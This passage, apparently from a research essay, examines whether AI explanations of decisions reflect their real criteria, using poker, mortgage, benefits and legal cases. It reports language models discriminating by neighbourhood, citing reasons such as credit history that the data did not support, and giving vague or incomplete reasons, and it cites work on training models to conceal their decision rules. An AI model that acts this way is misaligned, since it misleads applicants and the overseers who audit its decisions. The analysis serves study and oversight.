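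In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule required a raise, but the model called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang found 218 such contradictions in 1,928 decisions. All but one or two were more cautious than the rule, which is less striking given that any departure from "raise" counts as cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, contradicted the rule in only about 3% of decisions.

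When Wang told Claude Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so part of the problem was that the model treated the rule as optional. The rule came from Wang's prompt, and the model may never have adopted it as its own criterion. Wang's comparison would still detect the contradiction, but a test that only compared the final decision with the move would find almost perfect agreement.

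### Using explanations without relying on them

Mayne and colleagues argue that people shouldn't discard models' explanations just because they are imperfect. Their results strongly support this for someone who wants a general picture of how a model treats a certain kind of case. Reading a paragraph of explanation cut a predictor's errors from 275 to 180 in every thousand, a substantial benefit for little effort.

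However, 77 of GPT-5.2's 180 remaining errors would come from cases where all five predictors were wrong, so asking several readers for a second opinion wouldn't help there.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when a model needs the steps to reach its answer, as in a hard calculation. But a model can screen a résumé, or make many other approval decisions, without writing anything, and then give neutral-sounding grounds for either outcome. Mayne and colleagues expect this problem to become more common, because more capable models will need to write out fewer steps.

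*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that developers can also deliberately conceal a model's criteria by training it to give reasons that contain no trace of the rule that determines its decisions. Anyone checking a model's decisions therefore has to change the inputs and see how the decisions change, as well as read the explanations.

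A tester can still use a model's explanation to choose which feature to change first, but also has to think of features the explanation leaves out and test those. Karvonen and Marks varied candidates' names because discrimination in hiring is a familiar problem, and nothing in the models' reasoning would have prompted them to. Even when a test confirms a stated reason, an applicant may not learn from it how much would have to change to turn a refusal into an approval.

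## Mortgage denials and their reason codes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require US lenders to give rejected loan applicants the specific, principal reasons for the denial. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in the Reasons* that the rule treats a reference to the lender's internal standards or policies as insufficient, so a letter that cites only "credit policy" doesn't comply.

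Mortgage lenders also report their decisions to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). For each denial, they choose one or more reason codes from a list of nine.

| Code | Reason | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt-to-income ratio | Debt payments compared with income |
| 2 | Employment history | Length or stability of work |
| 3 | Credit history | Past borrowing and repayment |
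| 4 | Collateral | The property that secures the loan |
| 5 | Insufficient cash | Money for the down payment and closing costs |
| 6 | Unverifiable information | Facts the lender couldn't confirm |
| 7 | Incomplete application | Missing documents or answers |
| 8 | Mortgage insurance denied | An insurer's refusal to cover the loan |
| 9 | Other | Anything else |

The denial letter to the applicant and the reason code in the government's data are separate records. Researchers mostly work with the codes because the government publishes them.

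### How the rules apply to AI

Chase's *CFPB: Borrowers Entitled to Explanation for Credit Denial* describes a May 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, which told lenders that they must explain denials even when they use algorithms they may not fully understand. The circular only interprets the law, so the Act and the regulation would still apply if the bureau withdrew it. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), several federal agencies likewise said that existing law covers automated systems just as it covers other practices.

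Agarwal and colleagues point out that the regulation dates from when lenders wrote their own notices. It's unclear, for example, whether a reason drafted by a language model must be traceable to a fact in the application, or who is accountable when a lender relies on another company's model.

The larger recent change concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without good justification. The bureau has eliminated disparate impact from its approach, according to Scottsdale REALTORS's *Leveling Up for Fair Housing* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general dispute that federal agencies can rewrite the law this way, and they describe disparate-impact claims as still enforceable in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. This dispute doesn't affect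 the separate duty to give reasons.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A proxy is a feature that carries information about something else, as a ZIP code can about race. In 2023, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), Barr said such risks were greater when a bank couldn't understand how data informed a model's credit decisions. The campaign group Better Markets complains that the AI framework of another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignores the fair-lending risk when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

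### One application in two neighbourhoods

Paired-application audits of lending use the same method as Karvonen and Marks's résumé tests. Earlier audits of language models as mortgage underwriters usually stated the applicant's race and looked only at who got the loan. Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead and compared the reason codes as well as the decisions.

The researchers started with real 2023 applications for home purchase loans in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Lenders had denied every application and recorded at least one reason code for each. Each application came from a census tract, a small statistical area, whose population was at least 50% Black, at least 50% Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. For each application, the researchers looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White, less than 20% Hispanic and within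 10% of the original tract's relative income. They found matches for 8,373 applications.

Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then judged both versions of each of the 8,373 applications under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

The table works through one pair, with invented figures in the format that the models received.

| | Minority-tract version | White-tract version |
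|---|---|---|
| Income | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Loan amount | $310,000 | $310,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 46% | 46% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% | 90% |
| Tract income compared with metropolitan area | 92% | 95% |
| Tract minority population | 78% | 17% |
| Model's decision | Deny | Deny |
| Model's reason codes | Debt-to-income ratio, collateral | Debt-to-income ratio |

The decision is the same in both versions, so comparing approvals alone would show no difference. But the minority-tract version has an additional reason code, collateral, even though the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the property's value) is 90% in both. Nothing about the applicant or the house explains the extra code.

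Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement with the lender by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct codes across the two. If the real lender had cited the debt-to-income ratio and credit history, the White-tract version would share one code out of two, for a score of 0.50, and the minority-tract version would share one out of three, for a score of 0.33.

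If the model had approved the White-tract version, the pair would have counted towards the gap in denial rates instead. The researchers used McNemar's test, which checks whether the decisions that differ between the two versions favour one neighbourhood more often than chance would explain.

### The gaps in decisions

Three of the four models denied the minority-tract versions clearly more often than the White-tract versions. Llama-3.1-8B did so in all 15 combinations of state and group. Its largest gap was in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34.0% of the White-tract versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version adapted for financial work, had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B had them in 11. Gaps were generally larger for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones.

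The New York figures correspond to 204 denials with the original minority tracts and 127 with the White ones, among 373 applications. The model therefore denied at least 77 applications with the minority tract that it approved with the White one, or at least 38% of its minority-tract denials. In those cases, the neighbourhood was a decision criterion by the strictest definition.

"Neighbourhood" here combines two variables, because the tract's relative income could change slightly along with its minority share. The matching kept the income difference small, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. A third version of each application, with only the minority share changed, would have isolated the effect of that share.

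### The gaps in reasons

Mistral-7B made almost the same decisions on the minority-tract and White-tract versions of the applications. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it denied 20.9% of each. But among the applications it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reason codes for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-tract denials and 7.7% of the White-tract denials. Those percentages fit 40 and 6 of the same 78 applications, in which case changing the tract added "Other" to at least 34 explanations.

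The table compares the four models when given no instruction about bias. The last two columns show how many of the 15 combinations of state and group had a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Average gap in denial rates | More codes for minority tracts | Codes cited more often for minority tracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 14 | Collateral (13) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | Insufficient cash (8), credit history (7), collateral (6) |
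| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 12 | Collateral (11), other (11), unverifiable information (5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 8 | Incomplete application (9), other (8), unverifiable information (7) |

Most differences in the number of codes were small. The largest for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.46 codes against 2.27. Differences in how often models cited particular codes were often larger. In New York, the same model cited collateral in 39.7% of Hispanic-tract versions and 25.4% of White-tract versions.

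Credit history is the most revealing code because the applications contained no credit information. Llama-Open-Finance-8B still cited it for 52.6% of the Black-tract applications in Georgia and 45.9% of their White-tract versions. The gap of about seven points comes from the neighbourhood. The 45.9% is arguably worse, because it means the model regularly cited credit history without any credit data, whatever the neighbourhood.

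Qwen2.5-7B has the different fault of citing too many codes. The prompt told the models to choose only codes that were a meaningful factor, but Qwen chose between 4.5 and 6 of the nine on average, and a list that long hardly identifies the principal reasons. Its frequent use of "Incomplete application" is easier to defend, because the prompt left out credit scores, savings and employment. But the prompt left them out of both versions, so the omission can't justify citing the code more often for Black-tract applications in Illinois (78.1%) than for their White-tract counterparts (66.7%).

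### Whether the list forces the mismatch

None of the nine codes covers the neighbourhood, so when the neighbourhood causes a denial, the model apparently must record another reason. A closed list therefore seems certain to create some mismatch between the stated reasons and the actual criteria.

The argument is right that the stated reasons omit a criterion. At least 77 of Llama-3.1-8B's denials in New York depended on the tract, and no available code identifies the tract as a reason. But the stated reasons may still be true. Many of these applications were probably borderline. If the applicant in the worked pair had been approved in the White tract, she might also have been approved in the original tract with a debt-to-income ratio of 36%. Her debts and her neighbourhood would then both be criteria, and a model that recorded only her debts would have given a true but incomplete reason.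 "Other" would also be accurate, but she couldn't learn from it why she was denied.

The list of codes doesn't explain why a model would cite a credit history that wasn't in the application, since the list also included accurate codes.

Collateral is harder to classify. A model might treat the neighbourhood as information about what the house would sell for, and "Collateral" is the nearest code for that. If so, the extra citations are an imprecise report of the real criterion. The applicant would still be misled, since she would probably take "Collateral" to mean a problem with her house or her down payment. Adding a tenth code for neighbourhood characteristics would test whether the models cite collateral only because the list lacks a better code. If so, they should switch to the new one.

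Adding reason codes helps only when the missing reasons are lawful. A tenth code for the racial makeup of the area would be useful only in an experiment, because lenders can't lawfully deny a mortgage on that basis and no regulator will put it on a form. The remedy is for lenders to stop using such criteria.

The published comparison by Agarwal and colleagues also leaves out the denials that the neighbourhood caused, which matter most for this argument. It covers only cases where a model denied both versions, since an approval has no codes to compare. The results therefore describe how the neighbourhood changes the explanation of a denial that would have happened anyway. The same data include the codes for the denials that the neighbourhood caused, and tabulating them would show which codes the models output instead of the neighbourhood.

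### Telling the models to be fair

The researchers reran every application with one of three extra instructions. The soft instruction was to make fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The explicit instruction was not to let the tract's characteristics influence the decision or the reason codes. The third instruction gave the model the role of a fair-lending examiner and warned that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

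| Model | No instruction | Explicit | Soft | Examiner role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

The explicit instruction more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap, by far the largest reduction in the table. The examiner role made three of the four models worse.

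The instructions also changed the stated reasons. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history about equally often for both versions. The explicit instruction improved this model's decisions the most, but it also led the model to cite credit history significantly more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations, with no evidence that those applicants had more credit problems.

Under the soft instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave Black-tract applicants in Illinois fewer codes than their White-tract counterparts, 4.39 against 5.21. It cited "Other" more often for the Black-tract versions (68.1% against 41.7%) and most of the specific codes less often. The shorter lists were therefore less useful, because an applicant can dispute a debt-to-income ratio or pay down a debt but can't act on "Other".

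Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models may respond to fairness instructions by becoming less specific, but the effect depends on how the instruction is worded. Across all four models, the reason code "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 20 of the 60 combinations without an instruction, 35 with the soft instruction and 29 with the examiner role. With the explicit instruction, their detailed results add up to only 15, perhaps because it mentioned the reason codes by name, while the other two mentioned only decisions.

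These comparisons also call for caution because the researchers sent every prompt in a single chat format, which wasn't the one Llama-3.1, Mistral or Qwen were trained on. This can change how strongly the system message, which contained the fairness instructions, affects a model's output.

### Comparing the models with real lenders

The models' codes matched the lenders' poorly. Average Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, depending on the model and group. Qwen scored lowest because it listed so many codes. If a lender gave one reason and a model gave five, including that one, the score would be 0.20.

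For the other three models, the match was usually slightly worse for the minority-tract version, by an average of 0.008 to 0.023. The lender had seen that exact version, so most of the codes that a model added for minority tracts were not ones the lender had used. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models generated these reasons themselves rather than reproducing the lenders' underwriting. The direction is consistent, but the differences are tiny.

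A mismatch between the model's stated reasons and the lender's is weak evidence that the model's are unfaithful, because the lender and the model made separate decisions using different information. If a lender correctly cited credit history because the credit report was full of missed payments, a model that wasn't given the report would still be wrong to cite credit history, even though doing so would raise its score.

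The lenders' codes are also an imperfect standard. A 2024 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that lenders were more likely to record "Other" for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, and less likely to record insufficient collateral. The models were more likely to give both reasons for applicants of colour. A model that matched the lenders perfectly could have learned to give these applicants a vague reason more often.

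### How far the results extend

Lenders who adopt language models will probably choose larger ones than these, and they know far more about an applicant than the prompt contained. A model given only an income, a loan amount and two ratios may rely heavily on the tract because it has little other information, and it might rely on the tract less if it also had a credit score. The prompt also listed the minority share of the population on its own line, which no careful lender would do. The experiment shows how these models used that number when it was provided, but not whether a model would infer it from an address.

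Lenders had denied all the applications, so the results don't cover applicants whom a lender would have accepted. The experiment also had no human reviewer, who might have caught some of the baseless codes or passed them on.

Newer models did better in an audit that used a different cue. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five large, current models 12 consumer credit files, each repeated with 40 names chosen to suggest race and sex. The models rated the files from 1 to 5, approved or rejected them, and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons across lending, hiring and medical triage showed a gap between demographic groups that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The rating results ruled out a gap as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the loan ranking results did not.

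The two studies don't establish that larger models have solved the problem, because they used different cues as well as different models, and either could explain the difference in results. A name is a weaker signal than a line that reads "Tract minority population: 78%". Vohra and Ravikiran's models also answered only in numbers, so their audit would have found almost no disparity in Mistral-7B, whose disparity was almost entirely in its reasons.

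Mortgage companies' own checks may have the same gap. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, issued rules for overseeing AI in December 2025 and April 2026. Agarwal and colleagues say these rules focus mainly on monitoring outcomes.

### A lender whose menu lacked the real reasons

A Massachusetts case involves similar problems at a working lender. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the state's attorney general announced on July 10, 2025 that she had settled for $2.5 million with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used automated models to decide who got a loan and at what price. The settlement agreement, her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and settled without a trial, admitting no violation.

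Employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including the rank of their school, the type of degree and the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. Various versions of the menu left out some of these factors. The attorney general alleged that when the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked a different one.

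Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific one, an employee who couldn't see how the scoring model had reached its result had to work out why it had declined the application. The employee was in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had to guess at a cause from what seemed plausible.

The attorney general alleged that the resulting notices violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and state consumer law because they kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. She also alleged that Earnest knew or should have known that this was unfair or deceptive.

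A lender could have put degree type on its menu of reasons, unlike the racial makeup of a neighbourhood. The cohort default rate is a harder case, because the attorney general also alleged that using it had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest had stopped using it in its refinancing model in September 2017. Adding the rate to the menu would have made the notices more accurate without making the criterion lawful, though it might have helped applicants or regulators notice the problem sooner.

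The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year for unfair lending and to keep an inventory of them, including their parameters and when they were used. Earnest must also record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, and the outcome. An examiner could use these records to rerun the model on an old denial with a different school and compare the result with the reason on the notice.

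## Explanations that name a true reason and still mislead the applicant

A family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home that it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars it from admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, receives the rules and the application and explains that the family was denied because its assets exceed the limit, which rules out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but it doesn't mention the home. The family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, and the agency denies the application again because of the home.

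The family is invented, but the explanation is a real model output. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses the case to introduce a study of how language models explain decisions that follow written rules. An examiner would have to rerun Earnest's scoring model to find out why it had declined someone. The housing rules, by contrast, are public, so a program can work out every reason for a denial and check an explanation against the full list. The language model took no part in the decision, so its hidden reasoning doesn't matter.

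### When changing the cited facts is enough

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if the applicant could turn the denial into an approval by changing only facts that the explanation cites.

The definition starts from a decision function *D*, which takes all the facts in an application and returns "allow" or "deny". A set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if removing any one fact ends that guarantee. Each minimal sufficient set counts as one reason. The family's denial has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. The pair {assets, home} also guarantees a denial, but it isn't minimal.

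A reason can consist of several facts. The federal food assistance program, SNAP, excludes people who are enrolled at least half-time in higher education and don't meet an exemption. Neither fact alone bars anyone, so the reason for the exclusion is the two facts together.

Some facts describe what the applicant is asking for, and Arunkumar V holds these fixed. If a student applies for a particular grant, advice to apply for a different kind of aid doesn't count as recourse. Δ is the set of cited facts that are not held fixed. The explanation is recourse-valid if *D* allows some version of the application that differs from the original only in the facts in Δ. Such a version exists if and only if Δ includes at least one fact from every reason.

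In the housing case, if the explanation cites only the assets, changing them cannot help the family, because it still owns the home and that guarantees a denial. If the explanation cites both the assets and the home, the family can change both, and the agency then approves the family because it meets the other rules.

The general proof works the same way. If an explanation cites none of the facts in a reason for denial, those facts stay the same and guarantee another denial. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would help, the other facts must guarantee the denial by themselves, so they contain a complete reason that the explanation missed. Logicians already knew this result. Arunkumar V uses it to predict from the rules alone which explanations will fail, before any model writes them.

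When an applicant is refused for several overlapping reasons, telling her one of them can be enough to give her recourse. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with less than a year in their job who also has either a low income or high debts. An applicant with all three problems is refused for two reasons. One is her short time in the job combined with her low income, and the other is her short time in the job combined with her high debts. A letter that cites only the first still gives her recourse, because neither reason will apply once she has been in her job for a year.

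A reason can therefore be true without being complete, and completeness is also different from recourse.

| Applicant | Explanation cites | True | Complete | Gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family with excess assets and a home | Assets | Yes | No | No |
| The same family | Assets and home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student excluded from SNAP | Lack of an exemption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person on a lifetime sex-offender register, applying for public housing | The registration | Yes | Yes | No |

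The last row uses a stricter version of the measure, which also holds fixed anything a person can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. In the experiments below, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete.

### How often one reason falls short

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into small programs. Four control what people may do in computer systems, such as who may edit a document. The other three decide eligibility for SNAP, public housing and federal student aid. Each program uses between 5 and 10 facts, few enough that a computer could go through every combination.

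In six of the seven systems, when a denial had two or more reasons, addressing only one of them failed to reverse the denial in 95% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, a set of rules for a code repository, every reason included the user's role, and addressing any one reason was enough to reverse the denial.

Denials with several reasons were also very common in the benefit programs. They made up 2,204 of the 2,292 denials for public housing and 2,176 of the 3,108 for SNAP. But these counts give every combination of facts equal weight, even combinations that are rare among real applicants, which can greatly inflate the share of denials with several reasons. Suppose a program has five separate grounds for exclusion. Of the 32 possible combinations, 31 lead to a denial, and 26 of those 31 (84%) involve two or more grounds. If each ground instead applied to 5% of real applicants, independently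 of the others, only about 10% of denials would involve two or more. The true share is probably higher than 10%, because grounds such as large savings and owning a home tend to occur together. The study doesn't show how many families are denied on several grounds.

The benefit programs also contain many denials that nobody can fix. In public housing, unchangeable facts alone were enough for a denial in 86% of the combinations with several reasons for denial. A good explanation would make clear to these applicants that no change will help, but Arunkumar V didn't measure whether the models' explanations did this.

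### True reasons and useful ones

For the main experiment, Arunkumar V drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420. Twenty models received the rules, the request and the decision, and explained each denial five times, though the largest models explained only the denials with several reasons. The study scored 141,750 explanations across all the prompts. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and the program then checked whether changing those facts could help. Arunkumar V also labelled a sample of 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as the model's 95% of the time.

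The study then tested whether ordinary checks of correctness could pick out the explanations that gave recourse. It measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a check scores a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

The main check was whether the explanation named a reason that the rule system had reported. For smaller open models on denials with one reason, the check had an AUROC of 0.93, which for a yes/no check means that explanations that gave recourse passed 86 percentage points more often than those that didn't. On denials with several reasons, the AUROC was 0.49, and explanations that gave recourse passed slightly less often than the others. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the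 applicant with another denial.

Better models gave recourse far more often. When there were several reasons, models of 8 to 21 billion parameters gave recourse in 23% to 70% of cases, while the five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, did so in 92% to 99%. Four open models gave recourse in 40% to 77% of cases, and in 89% to 99% when they reasoned at length first. The table shows the share of explanations that gave recourse, averaged over each group of models.

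| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models | Facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

The drop in the last row is larger than occasional omissions would explain. If a frontier model missed each reason independently, 99% success with two reasons would imply about 98% with four. The prompt's limit of two to four sentences does not seem to explain the drop either, since overall results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna barely changed when they could write as much as they needed in a letter to the applicant. More reasoning effort on these hard cases raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Haiku only from 76% to 78%. Only 34 denials fall in this row, so the exact figures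 are uncertain.

### Prompts that help

Arunkumar V gave three small models the most natural instruction, to tell the person exactly what would have to change, but the share of responses that gave recourse moved only slightly, by between −6 and +2 percentage points.

Asking for every rule that caused the denial worked much better. All 14 open models that had started below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 points. The small models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and most of these models also cited more facts unrelated to the denial.

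That side effect shows a weakness in the measure. An explanation that cites everything the applicant could change counts as recourse-valid whenever any change could work. A developer who trained a model on this score alone would probably get long lists, like the ones Qwen2.5-7B produced for mortgages. Arunkumar V therefore also reports what share of the cited facts belong to a real reason.

An agency that runs the rules can avoid much of the problem by computing the reasons and giving them to the model. With every reason in the prompt, the three small models gave recourse 95% of the time on average. Even a strong model did badly when it had to explain a decision without access to the rules. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

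### Asking a judge the right question

LLM judges asked to rate correctness missed the same problem as the automatic checks. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations of denials that had several reasons, scoring from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, and their ratings barely differed between useful and useless explanations.

The judges also rated whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the cited facts and nothing else.

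| Judge | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would changing them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The first two judges could clearly work out the consequences but didn't do so when asked only whether the stated reason was true. They had little reason to, since a stated reason can be true even if there is another one. A developer who optimised explanations against the first question would therefore give the model no incentive to mention the family's home. As the Qwen result shows, the second question is useful only if the judge can answer it reliably, so a developer needs to test judges on some cases with known answers.

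### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change. To test the advice itself, Arunkumar V extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed, applied them to the request and ran the rules again.

Three small models were required to say what should change. More than 80% of their explanations proposed a specific change, but following it led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. Even among recourse-valid explanations, the advice worked only 59% to 64% of the time. When 13 models, including Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, explained the denial to the applicant, the best rate for any of them was 56%. These models were asked why the request had failed, so some explanations may not have proposed a specific change. Nobody has checked this second extraction step by hand.

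No applicants took part in the study. Some people would ask the agency whether anything else stood in their way before selling investments or moving money. Arunkumar V tested language models as readers. When given only one true reason, the models chose a set of facts that would have fixed everything in 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when given every reason. This suggests that readers can't easily guess what an explanation leaves out, but it isn't evidence about how people behave.

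Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions include every reason, or at least a warning that there is more than one. The warning takes little effort to add, and it would have been enough to prompt the housing family to ask another question. The recommendation is less suitable for computer security, where a full list of reasons could help an attacker probe the rules.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

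In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so it didn't help her understand why she was refused.

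CK used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to request information about the assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet broke this rule by neither giving CK the information nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. Another Austrian court then had to enforce that decision and asked what the company must do in practice.

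The Court answered that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" when the company used her data to produce a result such as a credit profile. The passage, which datenschutz notizen quotes, also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, which the Court thought wouldn't be intelligible on its own anyway. The Court suggested a company might instead tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

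A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure that lets the regulator or court examine the material without exposing it to competitors.

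Suppose a European housing agency used software to make the same decision about the family, and the family asked for an explanation. An answer that described only the asset limit would probably be inadequate. It would omit the family's ownership of a home and the rule about it, both of which the procedure also used. The Court's suggestion about different data supports this conclusion, because lower assets alone would not have changed the result.

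The agency would have a better argument if its software stopped at the first rule the family failed, because the agency could then say it had never applied the rule about homes. But stopping there would be part of the procedure, so an accurate description would have to mention it, and that would warn the family that it might fail other rules too.

The judgment is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. A company might accurately describe how its score uses income, debts and payment history without identifying which of them led to the refusal. The judgment also concerns information that a person requests, so it doesn't directly set a standard for the reasons given in the refusal letter.

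### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces an earlier AI law that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The act covers software that helps make decisions about people in areas such as housing, lending, insurance, employment and public benefits, but only if the software's output plays more than a trivial part in the decision and affects the outcome.

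The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* requires an organisation to send the person a plain-language account of the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person can also have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review. The act leaves the details of the notice to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by the day the act takes effect. His department published a draft on August 11, 2026, revised it on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, but has not yet issued the final version.

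The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is stricter about reasons than the Court of Justice. The notice must state the principal reasons accurately and "with specificity", and it must not mislead. As under federal credit law, a reference to internal standards isn't enough. An organisation that can't accurately explain the principal reasons doesn't comply. An organisation may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person that it has done so.

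Some of the October draft's examples are vague. It accepts "the applicant's health condition information" as a specific reason, although this identifies a kind of data and not what was wrong with it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), Kerry Thornhill criticises the draft on this point. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to challenge. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record or the way the employer applied its rule.

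The housing letter would meet the August draft's requirement for specific and accurate reasons, since it names the asset limit and the family did exceed it. But it would probably fail a separate requirement that the notice disclose any personal data that led to an automatic denial. The assets and the home are each automatic grounds for denial, so this requirement most naturally means that the notice must disclose both. If the software stops at the first failed rule, however, the agency could argue that the home played no part in the denial.

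This requirement wouldn't help in every case. The student's enrolment and her lack of an exemption lead to a denial only in combination, so it's unclear whether either is an automatic factor. In a scoring model, dozens of facts may each lower the score by a few points. For these decisions, the draft requires organisations to give only the principal reasons. Those reasons can be true, yet an applicant who deals with all of them may still be below the pass mark. If an organisation turned someone down because information was missing, the draft requires it to tell them what it would need to make a decision, but it doesn't require this for other denials.

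Business groups want the final rules to cover less. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to exclude software that only applies fixed cut-offs, because it exercises no discretion of its own. The October draft already goes partway towards this. It presumes that software influenced a decision when a person reviewed the output and the outcome matched it, but an organisation can rebut the presumption by pointing to hard cut-offs that it applies consistently. Consumer groups object to loopholes in general. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft rules would let organisations avoid responsibility for harm.

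The Chamber is right that people chose the cut-offs and the software only applies them. But the applicant faces the same difficulty, and an organisation can most easily compute a complete list of reasons when the cut-offs are fixed. The public housing limits are fixed cut-offs. If Colorado excludes such cut-offs from the act, an agency there could send a family the letter about its assets, and the family would have no right under the act to be told about the home.

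## ChatGPT rationales in the cancellation of US humanities grants

The public housing rules list every ground for a denial. In April 2025, by contrast, two US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants using a criterion they never defined, and ChatGPT wrote many of the stated reasons.

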